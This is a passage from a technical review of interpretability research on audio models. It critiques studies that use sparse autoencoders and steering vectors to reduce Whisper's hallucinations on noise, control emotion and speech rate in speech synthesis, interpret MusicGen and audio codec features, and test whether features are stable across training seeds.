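*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, from June 2026, fixes several of these problems. Aparin, Popov and colleagues selected features and tuned steering strengths on 61,896 clips without speech, then tested on 26,963 others. The test clips come from parts of WHAM and FSD50K that were not used for tuning, and from UrbanSound8K, which was not used for tuning at all. About 11% of the FSD50K test clips have labels for speech, music or human sounds, but leaving them out changes Whisper-small's hallucination rate by only about one percentage point.

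A clip passes Whisper's built-in filters, and so counts as a hallucination, if

$$p < 0.6 \quad \text{or} \quad l > -1$$

where p is the no-speech probability and l is the average log-probability of the pieces of text in the transcript. A value of −1 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% per piece. Whisper therefore keeps a transcript it is confident about even if p is 0.9. This looser rule helps to explain why the starting rate for Whisper-small is 73% here and at most 51% in *AudioSAE*. It is closer to what a user would see, but it still doesn't involve reading the text. A confident empty transcript would count as a hallucination.

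Aparin, Popov and colleagues compared multiplying features with adding a multiple of each feature's average value. Adding worked better with few features, probably because it also affects inactive ones. They chose 25 features for Whisper-small and 10 for large-v3. The plain vector is the difference between the average activations of clips that Whisper rejects and those it accepts.

The transcripts that the study does score are those of real speech, in English (WER) and Chinese (character error rate, CER):

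| Model and steering | Noise accepted as speech | WER, LibriSpeech clean | WER, LibriSpeech other | CER, FLEURS | CER, AISHELL-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, none | 72.63% | 3.50% | 10.28% | 21.96% | 26.98% |
| Small, plain vector, layer 12 | 65.55% | 3.53% | 8.75% | 32.25% | 32.95% |
| Small, plain vector, layers 6, 9 and 12 | 40.60% | 4.98% | 10.76% | 62.38% | 39.67% |
| Small, SAE, layer 11 | 38.07% | 4.12% | 9.06% | 33.57% | 35.70% |
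| Small, SAE, layer 12 | 14.11% | 4.45% | 11.34% | 79.01% | 92.98% |
| Large-v3, none | 86.88% | 2.11% | 4.02% | 9.29% | 10.54% |
| Large-v3, plain vector, layer 32 | 82.37% | 4.11% | 6.73% | 5.62% | 14.21% |
| Large-v3, SAE, layer 32 | 29.03% | 2.38% | 4.87% | 42.87% | 39.27% |
| Large-v3, SAE, layers 26 and 32 | 27.33% | 3.70% | 7.58% | 59.92% | 66.24% |

This comparison is better evidence for SAE steering than the first study. Whisper-small mistakes similar amounts of noise for speech whether it is steered with the SAE at layer 11 or the plain vector at three layers, but the SAE does less damage on all four speech datasets. In large-v3, the SAE at layer 32 removes far more false detections than the plain vector and also has lower English error rates.

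However, the advantage may not come from sparsity, because the team used a trained classifier to choose the SAE features but only a difference of averages to make the plain vector. A fairer comparison would steer along the weights of a classifier trained on the original activations. The team trained such classifiers at every layer, and these predicted hallucinations about as well as the classifiers trained on SAE features. On the full test set, the AUC averaged over layers was 0.76 against 0.74 for Whisper-small and 0.77 against 0.80 for large-v3. The study doesn't report steering along these classifiers' weights or along a random direction.

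The strongest steering of Whisper-small makes its Chinese transcripts useless, raising CER on AISHELL-1 from 27% to 93%. The lack of Chinese in the SAEs' training data can't account for all of this increase, because reconstruction without steering raised CER only to 36%, averaged over layers. Perhaps the selected features also separate familiar speech from unfamiliar speech, so the model treats Chinese partly as noise. Accented or noisy English would be a good test of this idea.

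For large-v3, the paper's headline figure of 27.33% comes from steering two layers. Steering layer 32 alone gives 29.03%, but its WER on clean English is 2.38%, compared with 3.70% for two layers, which seems a much better compromise. The right strength also depends on the layer. The team tuned it at the last layer and reused it elsewhere, which gave a WER of 124% at layer 1 of Whisper-small.

Fine-tuning still works better than SAE steering. Calm-Whisper, which retrains a few attention heads in large-v3's decoder, lowers the hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K to 15.51%, with a WER of 2.19% on clean English. Steering layer 32 through the SAE gives a hallucination rate of 30.68% and a WER of 2.38%. If Calm-Whisper's rate uses the same definition of a hallucination, SAE steering is mainly of interest to people who can't or don't want to retrain the model.

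### Laughter, gender and speech rate in CosyVoice3

Steering is easier to judge in a text-to-speech model because anyone can listen to the output. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin and colleagues labelled features and then changed three of them in layer 20 of CosyVoice3.

Gemini 3.0 Pro labelled each feature from examples of where it was active. For a text feature, the team gave Gemini the surrounding text with the active piece marked. For an audio feature, they provided one-second clips centred on the active speech token, and for a mixed feature they provided both. Gemini described in one sentence what the examples had in common, and later rated other examples from 0 to 10 for how well they matched that label.

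| Type | Feature | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1376 | The word "British" in descriptions of a speaker's accent |
| Text | 1330 | Four-digit years |
| Audio | 1225 | The consonant "k" |
| Audio | 233 | Human laughter |
| Mixed | 164 | Stutters, false starts and hesitation |
| Mixed | 661 | The word "middle", written or spoken |

Feature 1376 responds to the written word "British" in an instruction, so it doesn't explain how the model produces a British accent. The position where a feature activates matters because a labelling method based only on the resulting speech might have mistaken this one for an accent feature.

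For steering, Koriagin and colleagues added α times a typical value of the feature and decoded the result. They did this at every speech position, including the recording that tells the model which voice to copy, and left the text positions alone. They generated speech for 40 voices and 10 texts and scored it with other models:

| Feature and label | Measure | Lowered | Unsteered | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
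| 14834, laughter-like sounds | Probability of laughter | Not given | 0.015 | 0.791 (α = 60) |
| 11402, speaker's gender | Probability that the voice is male | 0.944 (α = −50) | 0.629 | 0.063 (α = 50) |
| 3024, speech rate | Seconds of voiced sound | 10.57 (α = −50) | 3.96 | 2.75 (α = 50) |

The gender feature moved both male and female voices towards the intended gender, so its effect wasn't limited to voices that were already close. Steering the speech-rate feature in one direction made voiced sound last 2.7 times as long, and steering it in the other made it last about 0.7 times as long. Reversing the sign of a random disturbance would be unlikely to reverse its effect on gender or speech rate, so these results partly make up for the lack of a random control. The laughter result has no such check, and a classifier might also label a damaged voice as laughter.

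These three features don't show how often steering a feature has the effect its label suggests. The team found candidate features using probes trained on labelled speech, then generated a few steered samples for each and scored the sound. The three reported features may therefore be among the most effective. A more informative test would be to steer 50 features chosen at random from those with convincing audio labels and report how many change the speech as expected.

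The paper doesn't define the "activation scale" that it multiplies, so it is also unclear how extreme a strength of 60 is. Suppose that a feature has a value of 5 on one token in 100 and is otherwise inactive. If the scale is the feature's average over all tokens, it is 0.05, and a strength of 60 gives 3, which is a normal value. If the scale is the average over active tokens only, it is 5, and a strength of 60 gives 300, which would never occur without steering. In the second case, the steering result would be weak evidence of how the model normally produces laughter.

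Koriagin and colleagues say that changing the speech rate preserves the spoken content, but they report no WER for the altered speech. Voiced sound can last longer because the model speaks more slowly, repeats words, or continues past the end of the sentence. Transcribing the output and counting words per second would distinguish these cases. They also report no listening test and no comparison with a plain steering vector.

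Steering one feature at layer 20 was enough to produce laughter, even though layer 20 was one of the worst layers for detecting laughter with one feature. In the probes, the best single feature at that layer separated laughter from neutral speech with an AUC of 0.695, compared with 0.929 at layer 16.

### Emotion in IndexTTS2

The emotion-control study by Du, Shi and colleagues has both controls that the CosyVoice3 study lacks. They trained an SAE on layer 16 of the language model in IndexTTS2, using 56,000 generated utterances. These covered 400 texts, each spoken in every combination of seven emotions and 20 voices. IndexTTS2 takes one reference recording for the voice and another for the style, so the team could change the emotion while keeping the text and voice the same.

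To choose features, the team compared emotional utterances with neutral ones that had the same text and voice. For each feature, it calculated

$$\Delta = r_{\mathrm{emotion}} - r_{\mathrm{neutral}}$$

where r is the share of utterances in which the feature is active at least once. The six features with the largest Δ form the steering vector. For anger, all six had a Δ of 1, so they were active in every angry utterance and in none of the neutral ones. The sets for anger, happiness and sadness had no features in common.

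One selected feature mainly affected pitch and loudness. Raising it increased the average pitch from 168 to 191 hertz, a little over two semitones, without a clear change in duration. So a feature chosen for its association with an emotion may control one component of that emotion. This fits the finding that a single feature was enough to move speech steadily towards happiness, while anger and sadness needed more than one.

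For the main test, the team steered 100 neutral utterances towards each emotion. "Emotion similarity" compares the result with real emotional recordings, and "speaker similarity" compares voices:

| Target | Steering | Emotion similarity | WER | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Six random features | 0.892 | 1.4% | 0.628 |
| Anger | Plain vector | 0.910 | 0.1% | 0.552 |
| Anger | Six selected features | 0.912 | 0.3% | 0.569 |
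| Happiness | Six random features | 0.813 | 6.0% | 0.461 |
| Happiness | Plain vector | 0.879 | 4.0% | 0.495 |
| Happiness | Six selected features | 0.885 | 2.2% | 0.515 |
| Sadness | Six random features | 0.858 | 1.7% | 0.637 |
| Sadness | Plain vector | 0.876 | 1.9% | 0.516 |
| Sadness | Six selected features | 0.880 | 1.5% | 0.481 |

The selected features score 0.002 to 0.006 higher than the plain vector in emotion similarity, which is too little to matter. Random features score close to them for anger and sadness. The results don't include unsteered speech, so it's hard to say whether random features make speech angrier or whether almost all speech scores high on this measure. The second explanation seems more likely, because features chosen by how strongly they respond to anger scored 0.822, well below the random features.

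A blind listening test with 20 people separates the methods more clearly. On a scale from 0 to 5, listeners rated how accurately the speech expressed the emotion and how natural it sounded:

| Steering | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Six random features | 1.82 | 3.22 |
| Plain vector | 3.10 | 3.38 |
| Six selected features | 3.22 | 3.49 |

Listeners heard the intended emotion far better with the six selected SAE features than with random ones, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model. The selected features beat the plain difference-of-averages vector by about a tenth of a point, and the paper gives no margin of error. This evidence suggests that the two methods control emotion about equally well.

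Steering had side effects on the voice. When neutral speech was steered towards anger or sadness, speaker similarity was lower with the selected features than with random ones. The team points out that its measure also reacts to pitch and speaking rate, which have to change to make a neutral voice sound angry. Steering emotional speech back towards neutral had a similar effect. For happy speech, speaker similarity was 0.301 with the selected features and 0.379 with the plain vector.

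The SAE may have an advantage when steering is strong. At a high setting, WER was 0.57% with SAE features and 2.86% with the plain vector, which dropped about 15% of the words in the worst case. But the paper doesn't show that the two vectors had the same length or produced equally strong emotion at that setting, so the plain vector's higher WER may be due to stronger steering.

### Speaking rate without a sparse autoencoder

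Verdini and colleagues provide a carefully designed example of direct steering. They used a standard algorithm to make a slower and a faster copy of each of 500 recordings of read speech without changing the pitch. The words and the speaker stay the same, so the difference between the average activations for the fast and slow copies mostly represents tempo. That difference, scaled to length 1, is the steering direction v.

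The team compared two ways to apply it. Adding moves every activation by the same amount. Clamping moves it only as far as necessary to reach a target t:

$$x' = x + (t - s(x))\,v$$

Here s(x) is the activation's current position along v, measured from the average for normal speech. If the target is 2, clamping moves an activation at 0.5 up to 2 and leaves one at 2 unchanged. Adding a fixed 2 moves them to 2.5 and 4, past the target. The difference builds up in a model that generates speech one token at a time, because each steered token becomes part of the input for the next.

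With a strong push towards slow speech, the results in words per second and WER were:

| Model | Unsteered | Adding | Clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 3.54, 6.6% | 0.56, 86.1% | 2.14, 8.6% |
| MOSS-TTS | 3.48, 13.5% | 0.67, 40.6% | 2.05, 9.1% |
| CosyVoice2 | 3.44, 7.3% | 2.13, 55.3% | 2.46, 16.2% |

With additive steering, 92% of Qwen3-TTS's utterances never ended on their own. Both SAE studies of speech synthesis steer additively, so they could have the same problem at high strengths. Setting a feature to a fixed value instead could avoid this.

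Clamping isn't always better than adding. With a target of 25% faster speech, clamping gave CosyVoice2 a WER of 17.6%. Adding gave a WER of 4.1% but sped speech up by only 16%. Both rules kept CosyVoice2's WER below 2% when slowing speech to about three quarters of the normal rate.

The team also had 36 listeners compare the quality of clamped speech from Qwen3-TTS with that of ordinary speech that the algorithm had stretched or compressed to the same rate. In 800 comparisons, they preferred the clamped version 48.2% of the time and the algorithm's version 40.8%, and heard no difference in the rest. Steering therefore sounds at least as good as editing the finished audio. Neither SAE study makes this useful comparison.

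The CosyVoice3 study does not report WER. This is more of a concern because CosyVoice2 uses a language model of the same size and family, and clamping that slowed its speech by a factor of 1.4 raised WER to 16.2%. Slowing CosyVoice3 by a factor of 2.7 with a single SAE feature would be a much better result if no words were lost, but showing that requires a transcript. Nobody has compared the two methods in the same model at the same speaking rate.

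Verdini and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires changing the tempo of speech without changing anything else. No simple edit turns a neutral sentence into a laughing one. An SAE might help in such cases because it learns its features without contrasting examples. So far, however, researchers have needed labelled or paired speech to decide which features to steer. The same recordings are enough to compute a steering vector without an SAE, and in the emotion study that vector worked almost as well as the SAE features.

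## Features in music generators and audio codecs

Speech researchers usually decide what they want to steer before they look for features. Singh and colleagues instead looked for features in MusicGen first, hoping to find patterns that musicians hadn't named. Researchers who study audio codecs have asked a narrower question, whether the compressed vectors contain separate features for properties such as pitch or accent.

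### How many features MusicGen yields

Singh and colleagues trained 40 SAEs, and 4,697 features passed their filter against rare and common ones. Adding up the four settings for each layer gives:

| Position in the model | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 in both | 2,793 | 68 |
| Layer 12 (large), 6 (small) | 448 | 57 |
| Layer 24 (large), 12 (small) | 712 | 8 |
| Layer 36 (large), 18 (small) | 298 | 11 |
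| Layer 46 (large), 22 (small) | 276 | 26 |

One SAE on layer 2 of the large model accounts for 2,344 of the retained features. This is half of the total, but only 3.6% of that SAE's 65,536 features. Only one of the small model's 20 SAEs has more than 50 retained features. The total is also higher than the number of distinct concepts, because several SAEs can find the same one. For example, three SAEs on layer 36 each had a feature for distorted rock.

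The team concludes that a larger model organises music so that concepts are easier to extract. The large model also had larger dictionaries, but that can't explain the whole difference. With k = 100, the large model's smaller dictionaries (8,192 features each) yielded 716 features in total, while the small model's larger ones (32,768 each) yielded 131. With k = 32, however, the large model's yielded 23 and the small model's 30, so the large model's advantage depends on the SAE's settings.

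Singh and colleagues also trained a small network to predict which layer a feature came from. It was right 50% of the time for the large model and 41% for the small one, which they take as a sign that the large model's layers have more distinct roles. But if they used all the features, always predicting layer 2 would be right 62% of the time for the large model and 40% for the small one. The comparison means little unless they balanced the features across layers, which they don't report doing.

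### Familiar concepts and patterns without a name

The team presents eight features that it labelled by hand:

| Familiar concepts | Patterns without a standard name |
|---|---|
| Taiko and other low drums | Electronic beeps and glitches |
| Hardstyle techno | One instrument holding a single note |
| Baroque harpsichord | Bell-like sounds that waver |
| Rock guitar solos | Romantic pop piano with a mechanical, computer-played sound |

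The patterns in the right-hand column are the better argument for using SAEs on music, because few people would have thought to train a probe for "single instrument, single note". That label could still be wrong, since a held note also has a steady spectrum and few new onsets. Playing the model a held chord would help separate these explanations. If the feature stayed active, it would represent steadiness rather than the number of notes. The harpsichord feature is similarly ambiguous. It also responds to baroque string music, so it might represent the style more than the instrument.

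These eight examples are weak evidence about most of the 4,697 features. All eight come from SAEs with k = 32, which produced only 12% of the total, and four come from a setting that kept 23 features. The large group in layer 2 may also be harder to name, since in the large model the average CLAP score between a feature's clips and its automatic labels was higher in deeper layers.

Some features in different layers respond to the same music. A layer-12 feature labelled "Wind-Dominated Folk Drone" shares five of its ten top-activating clips with a layer-36 feature labelled "Eastern European Folk Wind Music". Singh and colleagues suggest deeper layers may develop earlier features into more specific ones, but they note this evidence is observational. One could test the idea by removing the layer-12 feature and checking whether the layer-36 feature weakens.

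### Steering MusicGen

To steer MusicGen, the team scaled each feature's direction by its highest activation in the clips that activated it most strongly. They counted steering as an improvement if the output had higher CLAP similarity to those clips than an unsteered output from the same random seed.

| Layer of the large model | k = 32 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 44 of 149 (30%) | 96 of 408 (24%) |
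| 36 | 39 of 135 (29%) | 46 of 131 (35%) |
| 46 | 16 of 71 (23%) | 27 of 177 (15%) |

Altogether, steering moved the output towards the feature's own examples for only 268 of 1,071 features (25%). If the changes to the music were unrelated to the feature, similarity should rise about half the time, so a rate of 25% suggests that steering usually moved the output away from the examples. The steering may have been strong enough to damage the music and make it less similar to any real recording. The team compared only this strength with no steering, so weaker steering might have worked for more features.

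The listening test gave a much better result. Ten people each judged ten sets of clips. Each set contained an example of the target feature and three generated versions of the melody: one unsteered, one steered with the feature, and one steered with a random vector of the same length. When asked to choose the version that matched the example, listeners chose the feature-steered clip 66 times out of 100 and each of the other two 17 times.

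But these clips came from the 50 features that worked best by CLAP similarity, fewer than 5% of those tested. The test shows that some MusicGen features have audible effects, as the team intended, but not how well a typical feature works. If listeners could only guess on the other 1,021 features, they would choose the steered clip 35% of the time over the whole set, barely more than the 33% expected from guessing.

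The comparison also favours the features because they were the best 50 of 1,071, while the random directions were not selected. Out of 1,071 random directions, a few would probably also move the melody towards a given set of examples by luck. Choosing the best 50 of them in the same way would make the comparison fair. Generating new clips from different seeds for the 50 chosen features would show how much of their success was luck.

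### How codec vectors differ from transformer activations

MusicGen's tokens come from a version of EnCodec, so a codec's vectors are a step closer to the sound than MusicGen's activations. MusicGen's activations help predict what comes next and can draw on several seconds of earlier music through attention, so representing a style or genre is useful. A codec's vectors have to hold the details needed to rebuild a short stretch of waveform, and representing a style such as baroque would help little with that.

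Codec vectors can also be much smaller than those in music generators. EnCodec's have 128 entries, compared with 2,048 in the large MusicGen model. A good codec uses most of its limited capacity for almost any sound, which doesn't fit well with the assumption behind sparse autoencoders that only a few features are present at once.

The quantiser adds another complication. EnCodec first replaces a vector with the closest entry in one codebook, then uses a second codebook to approximate the remaining error, and so on. At 6 kilobits per second, it uses eight codebooks with 1,024 entries each. The quantised vector is the sum of one entry from each:

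$$\hat{e}_t = \sum_{q=1}^{8} c_q[i_{t,q}]$$

Here c_q is codebook q and i_{t,q} is the index of the entry chosen at time t. So every quantised vector is already an exact sum of eight entries from a dictionary of 8,192. An SAE could copy these codebooks into its decoder and need only eight active features per frame, but those features would be no easier to interpret than the codec's own tokens.

DiffRhythm, a model that generates full-length songs from text, uses an autoencoder without a quantiser. The autoencoder's vectors can take any value, so this shortcut isn't available.

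### Do sparse autoencoders work on EnCodec?

Aparin and colleagues abandoned EnCodec because their SAE learned only about as many live features as EnCodec's vectors have entries. The SAE had apparently found a new set of axes, not a larger dictionary of sparse features. Yet *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* reports training SAEs on two codecs, EnCodec and WavTokenizer, and on DiffRhythm's autoencoder, and describes all three as successful.

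The EnCodec experiments differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Vectors | Features | Active at once | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aparin and colleagues | Last encoder layer, before the quantiser | Not reported for EnCodec | Not reported for EnCodec | Number of live features |
| Audio-latents study | Discrete latent space | 2,048 to 16,384 | 5% to 45% of the dictionary | Probe accuracy and edited audio |
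| Codec study, March 2026 | After the quantiser, averaged over a recording | 256 to 2,560 | 7 to 64 | Accent classification |
| Codec study, September 2026 | After the quantiser, single frames | 1,280 | 13 | Change in predicted speaker traits |

The results don't really conflict. The sparsest EnCodec SAE in the audio-latents study keeps about 819 features active, more than six times the number of entries in the vector, so it would also fail by Aparin and colleagues' standard. The audio-latents team instead tested whether a linear classifier could read acoustic properties from the features, which doesn't require them to be sparse.

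In the March codec study, accent classification became much worse when researchers limited EnCodec's code to seven active features. All the codecs came close to their original scores once k, the number of active features, reached 25% of the dimension. For EnCodec that means at least 32 active features, which is again not very sparse.

Aparin and colleagues' low count may also partly reflect training without an auxiliary loss. The audio-latents study has a different weakness. Its SAEs divide the feature values h by their root mean square before decoding:

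$$f = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

The published loss puts the L1 penalty on h, not on f. Halving every entry of h halves the penalty but leaves f and the reconstruction unchanged. Training could therefore lower the penalty without switching any features off. This problem doesn't arise if the team's code applies the penalty to f.

A team would need to train the same SAE before and after EnCodec's quantiser to settle whether the codec has a sparse structure. Both runs would need k at or below 10% of the dimension and a remedy for dead features, and the team would need to report live features and reconstruction error for each.

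### Pitch, loudness and timbre

The audio-latents team trained its SAEs on about 31 hours of chorales, singing, drums, guitar and piano. Its linear classifiers had 66 classes for pitch, one per semitone, and 20 each for loudness and spectral centroid, which the team used as a proxy for timbre.

Pitch was easiest to predict, with an accuracy of 75% to 87% that barely changed with sparsity. Accuracy on loudness was 56% to 63% for EnCodec but only 17% to 49% for the other two models. The low scores overstate the error, because predicting a neighbouring loudness class counts as completely wrong.

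The pitch scores need more caution because the labels came from CREPE, a pitch tracker that gives one pitch per frame. About 60% of the audio is four-part chorales or drums, where a single pitch often makes little sense. If the team used mixed recordings, the classifier learned to predict CREPE's output, which isn't always a pitch a listener would name.

To edit a sound, the team added a multiple of one class's classifier weights to the features, rescaled the result and decoded it. Apart from the rescaling, this moves the codec's vector in one fixed direction. That direction can combine thousands of features, so a successful edit doesn't show that any single feature represents pitch. In the published example, a chord from a chorale, the edits changed pitch, brightness or loudness and left the other properties mostly unchanged. The team doesn't report error rates for these edits over a larger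 set of sounds.

It also used the classifiers to follow how DiffRhythm composes. The model starts from random noise and refines the vectors for the whole song over 32 steps. At each step, the team applied the SAE and the classifiers and averaged the predictions over all frames. It then measured how far each property had moved from its starting point towards its final value:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|p_{t,k} - p_{0,k}|}{|p_{T,k} - p_{0,k}|}$$

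Here p_{t,k} is the average prediction for class k at step t, K is the number of classes and T is the last step. Across 500 prompts, pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by timbre. Loudness was slowest and still had not settled by the end. The team concludes that DiffRhythm establishes pitch before it refines texture and dynamics.

This conclusion has two problems. By the formula, s_t is exactly 1 at the last step for every property, so loudness can't remain unresolved there unless the team used a different endpoint. The formula is also sensitive to classes that hardly change. If a class starts at 0.020, rises to 0.030 and ends at 0.021, its ratio at 0.030 is 10. Among 66 pitch classes, this one alone would add 0.15 to the average.

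Averaging over frames also means that "pitch" here is the overall mix of pitches in a 95-second clip, which can settle while the order of the notes is still changing. The classifiers were trained on clean recordings, and nobody knows how well they work on the half-finished vectors from early steps. Pitch may have settled first partly because its classifier was the most accurate. Researchers could test this by adding noise to the vectors of known recordings and measuring when each classifier starts to work.

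### Accent in four codecs

The March 2026 instalment of *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* examines how codecs represent accents. EnCodec and DAC learned mainly to reproduce sound, whereas Mimi and SpeechTokenizer also learned to imitate WavLM and HuBERT, respectively. The team first gave its classifiers for North American and British accents all the information in the SAE's features. It then gave one classifier a list of the active features without their values, and another the values in descending order without the features they belonged to.

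These are the F1 scores, averaged over the two accents, for the sparsest setting and an expansion factor of 2:

| Codec | k | Original vector | All feature information | Which features are active | Strengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 7 | 80.2 | 63.0 | 41.1 | 60.6 |
| DAC | 52 | 79.7 | 74.2 | 69.9 | 74.7 |
| Mimi | 26 | 88.8 | 82.4 | 80.7 | 49.9 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 52 | 92.4 | 87.9 | 85.2 | 68.6 |

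For Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, knowing which features are active is nearly enough to recognise the accent, as one would hope if features represent particular ways of speaking. For DAC, using only the strengths of the features works as well as combining them with which features are active.

EnCodec's score of 41.1 is exactly what a classifier gets by always answering "North American", since 69.9% of the test recordings have that accent. The set of active features apparently contained no usable information about accent. The team found that EnCodec's activity was concentrated in a small part of the dictionary, which would explain this result if most recordings activate nearly the same seven features. With an expansion factor of 5, the set of active features was more informative than their activation strengths, so EnCodec's pattern isn't stable across expansion factors.

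The study measures interpretability by how little the score drops between the original vector and the SAE features. By this measure, DAC ranks first in 13 of 16 settings for this pair of accents, and SpeechTokenizer ranks first in 14 of 16 when the task is to separate North American accents from accents outside both regions. But a small drop only means that the SAE features kept the information. DAC ranks highly even though its accent information hardly depends on which features are active, so naming the features wouldn't help anyone understand the accent. The codecs also had very different numbers of active features, which the team acknowledges may put EnCodec at a disadvantage.

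Recording conditions could explain why strengths work so well for DAC. If the British speakers in Vox-Profile come mostly from a few of its datasets, a classifier could be relying partly on the microphone or the room instead of the accent. Testing on accents recorded under the same conditions would rule this out.

The drop also varied with EnCodec's bitrate. With k = 7, it was 7.3 points at 1.5 kilobits per second, 17.3 at 6 and 17.8 at 12. EnCodec represents each frame as a sum of two codebook entries at the lowest rate, eight at the middle rate and sixteen at the highest. The team suggests that fewer codebooks make accent information easier to separate.

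### Steering age, gender and accent

In the September study, Wang and colleagues changed SAE features in five codecs and listened for the effect with automatic classifiers. They selected 30 features for each side of a pair, such as female and male voices. If r₁ and r₂ measure how often a feature is active in the two groups, its score is

$$s = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{r_1 + r_2 + \lambda\tau}$$

where τ is the median of r₁ + r₂ over the features that are ever active, and λ is 100. To steer from female to male, the team set the active "male" features to a strength α and the active "female" features to −α. Inactive features stayed at zero. At the highest strength, α = 20, the classifiers gave these results:

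| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Female to male | Probability of a female voice near 0 in all five codecs |
| Male to female | Near 1 in Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and Qwen3-TTS-Tokenizer, weaker in DAC and EnCodec |
| Senior to young | Lower predicted age in all five |
| Young to senior | Up to 52 years in SpeechTokenizer, but below the unsteered age in EnCodec |
| North American to British, and back | Shifts in the intended direction, but not always larger with more strength |
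| North American to South Asian | Modest and inconsistent |
| South Asian to North American | More consistent |

Some of these effects come from deleting features, not from pushing them in a chosen direction. At α = 0, female-to-male and male-to-female steering are the same operation, because both set the same 60 features to zero. This deletion alone sharply lowered the classifier's probability of a female voice when the input was a woman's voice, so the male-to-female results are better evidence of control.

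Setting features to a fixed value may explain why more steering sometimes worked less well. If a "male" feature naturally has a value of 8, setting it to 5 lowers it. Adding to the existing value would avoid this.

Steering randomly chosen features had a smaller effect in Mimi, the only codec where the team tried it. But the scoring formula gives much more weight to features that are active often. A feature with median activity that occurs only in female voices scores about 0.01, while one that is active 100 times as often, with a 60:40 split between female and male voices, scores 0.1. An average Mimi feature is active on only 1% of frames, so 60 random features would average fewer than one active per frame. Random steering may have had less effect because it changed less. A fair control would use random features that are active as often as the selected ones.

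Common features probably also carry other information about speech, which would help explain why steering generally raised WER and lowered predicted sound quality. Wang and colleagues conclude that the SAEs didn't fully separate speaker traits from the rest of the signal. They selected the features using the same recordings they steered, so the results don't show how well the features would work for new speakers.

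### Related groups of musical features

A list of separate features can hide how they relate to each other. In October 2026, Lin and Xia recovered such relations from the music encoders MuQ and MusicFM, using three SAEs trained on versions of the music a semitone apart. The relations took the form of rings of 12 chord features.

To choose the features that the three SAEs share at each moment, the team scales their scores to a common size. It then takes the highest score for each feature number across the three, and keeps the k feature numbers with the highest results. To find which feature lies one semitone above feature i, the team compares decoder directions:

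$$v(i, j) = \cos\left(w_i^{(s+1)},\, w_j^{(s)}\right)$$

Here w_i^{(s+1)} is the direction of feature i in the SAE for the higher version. The candidate match is the feature j in SAE s with the most similar direction. The team also compares with the lower version and rejects weak matches.

Alignment didn't make the individual features much better at recognising chords. On POP909, a collection of Chinese pop songs, these are the percentages correct for layer 2 of MuQ when the program knew where each chord began and ended:

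| Method | Root of the chord | Root and major or minor |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 84.2% | 81.5% |
| Features from an ordinary SAE | 83.8% | 79.5% |
| Features from the aligned rings | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The aligned SAE's advantage is that its features are easier to name. A few labelled examples are enough to name a whole ring, whereas the team needed the weights of a trained probe to find the right 24 features in the ordinary SAE. The rings formed without chord labels, but the team used a trained chord probe to choose which training checkpoint to evaluate, so the scores aren't entirely free of supervision.

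The ring that follows the musical key is more surprising and less certain. It appeared in MuQ but not in MusicFM. On FMAKv2, a set of 5,434 real recordings, it identified the key signature of 56.9% of songs, compared with 54.7% for a linear probe trained to do the same. But a hand-written rule that estimated the key from the chord rings got 64.1% on the same songs, even though it also had to tell major keys from minor ones. The chord features therefore contain at least as much information about the key as the ring that seems to represent it.

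The SAEs had this ring for the fourth note of the scale but none for the first or fifth, which matter at least as much in Western harmony. Linear probes could still detect both, though less well. Lin and Xia suggest that MuQ has no explicit concept for these notes and that the probes infer them from other information, such as chords. Alternatively, the SAE may have dropped weak signals for them because it can keep only 48 features at a time. If a probe on the SAE's reconstruction could detect the fourth note but not these two, that would suggest the SAE, not MuQ, is responsible for the missing rings.

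The team trained the main SAEs on synthesised songs without singing, but the rings don't depend on this training data. The two chord rings and the key ring also appeared in new SAEs trained on real recordings from POP909, and the new key ring identified 59.3% of key signatures on FMAKv2.

MuQ and MusicFM don't generate music, so nobody can steer them along these rings and hear the result. Training aligned SAEs on MusicGen would allow this. If its features formed the same rings, moving one step along the major-chord ring should raise the chord in the output by a semitone.

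## Checking whether the features are stable, specific and useful

Lin and Xia found their chord rings again when they trained new SAEs on different music. Few other findings about audio features have been replicated this way. A feature from a single training run could be an accident of that run. Even a feature that returns in every run could mix several concepts, or do only what a simpler tool can do. Much of the evidence on these questions comes from language models and applies to audio only by analogy.

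### Two training runs on the same activations

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. To see how much the seed matters, Aparin and colleagues trained two SAEs with different seeds on the same HuBERT activations. They compared features by when they were active. If A is the set of frames on which one feature is active and B is the set for the other, their intersection over union (IoU) is

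$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A feature counts as shared if any feature in the other SAE has an IoU with it above 0.5. Two features that are each active on 1,000 frames must therefore have at least 667 of those frames in common. Unrelated features almost never overlap that much. If each is active on a random 0.8% of frames, which is the average in these SAEs, their expected IoU is about 0.004.

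Dividing the paper's counts by the 6,144 features in each dictionary gives these shares:

| Comparison | Test audio | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, two seeds | Speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| HuBERT, two seeds | Sound effects (FSD50K) | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| HuBERT, two seeds | Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |
| HuBERT, same run, halfway and final | Speech | 25% | 41% | 59% | 82% | 71% |
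| HuBERT and Whisper | Speech | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, over 50% of the features remain consistent across seeds, but this holds in only three of the fifteen comparisons (layers 10 and 12 on speech, and layer 10 on music). The evidence comes only from HuBERT, since the paper reports no second seed for Whisper. There is also only one pair of runs per layer, so the margin of error can't be estimated.

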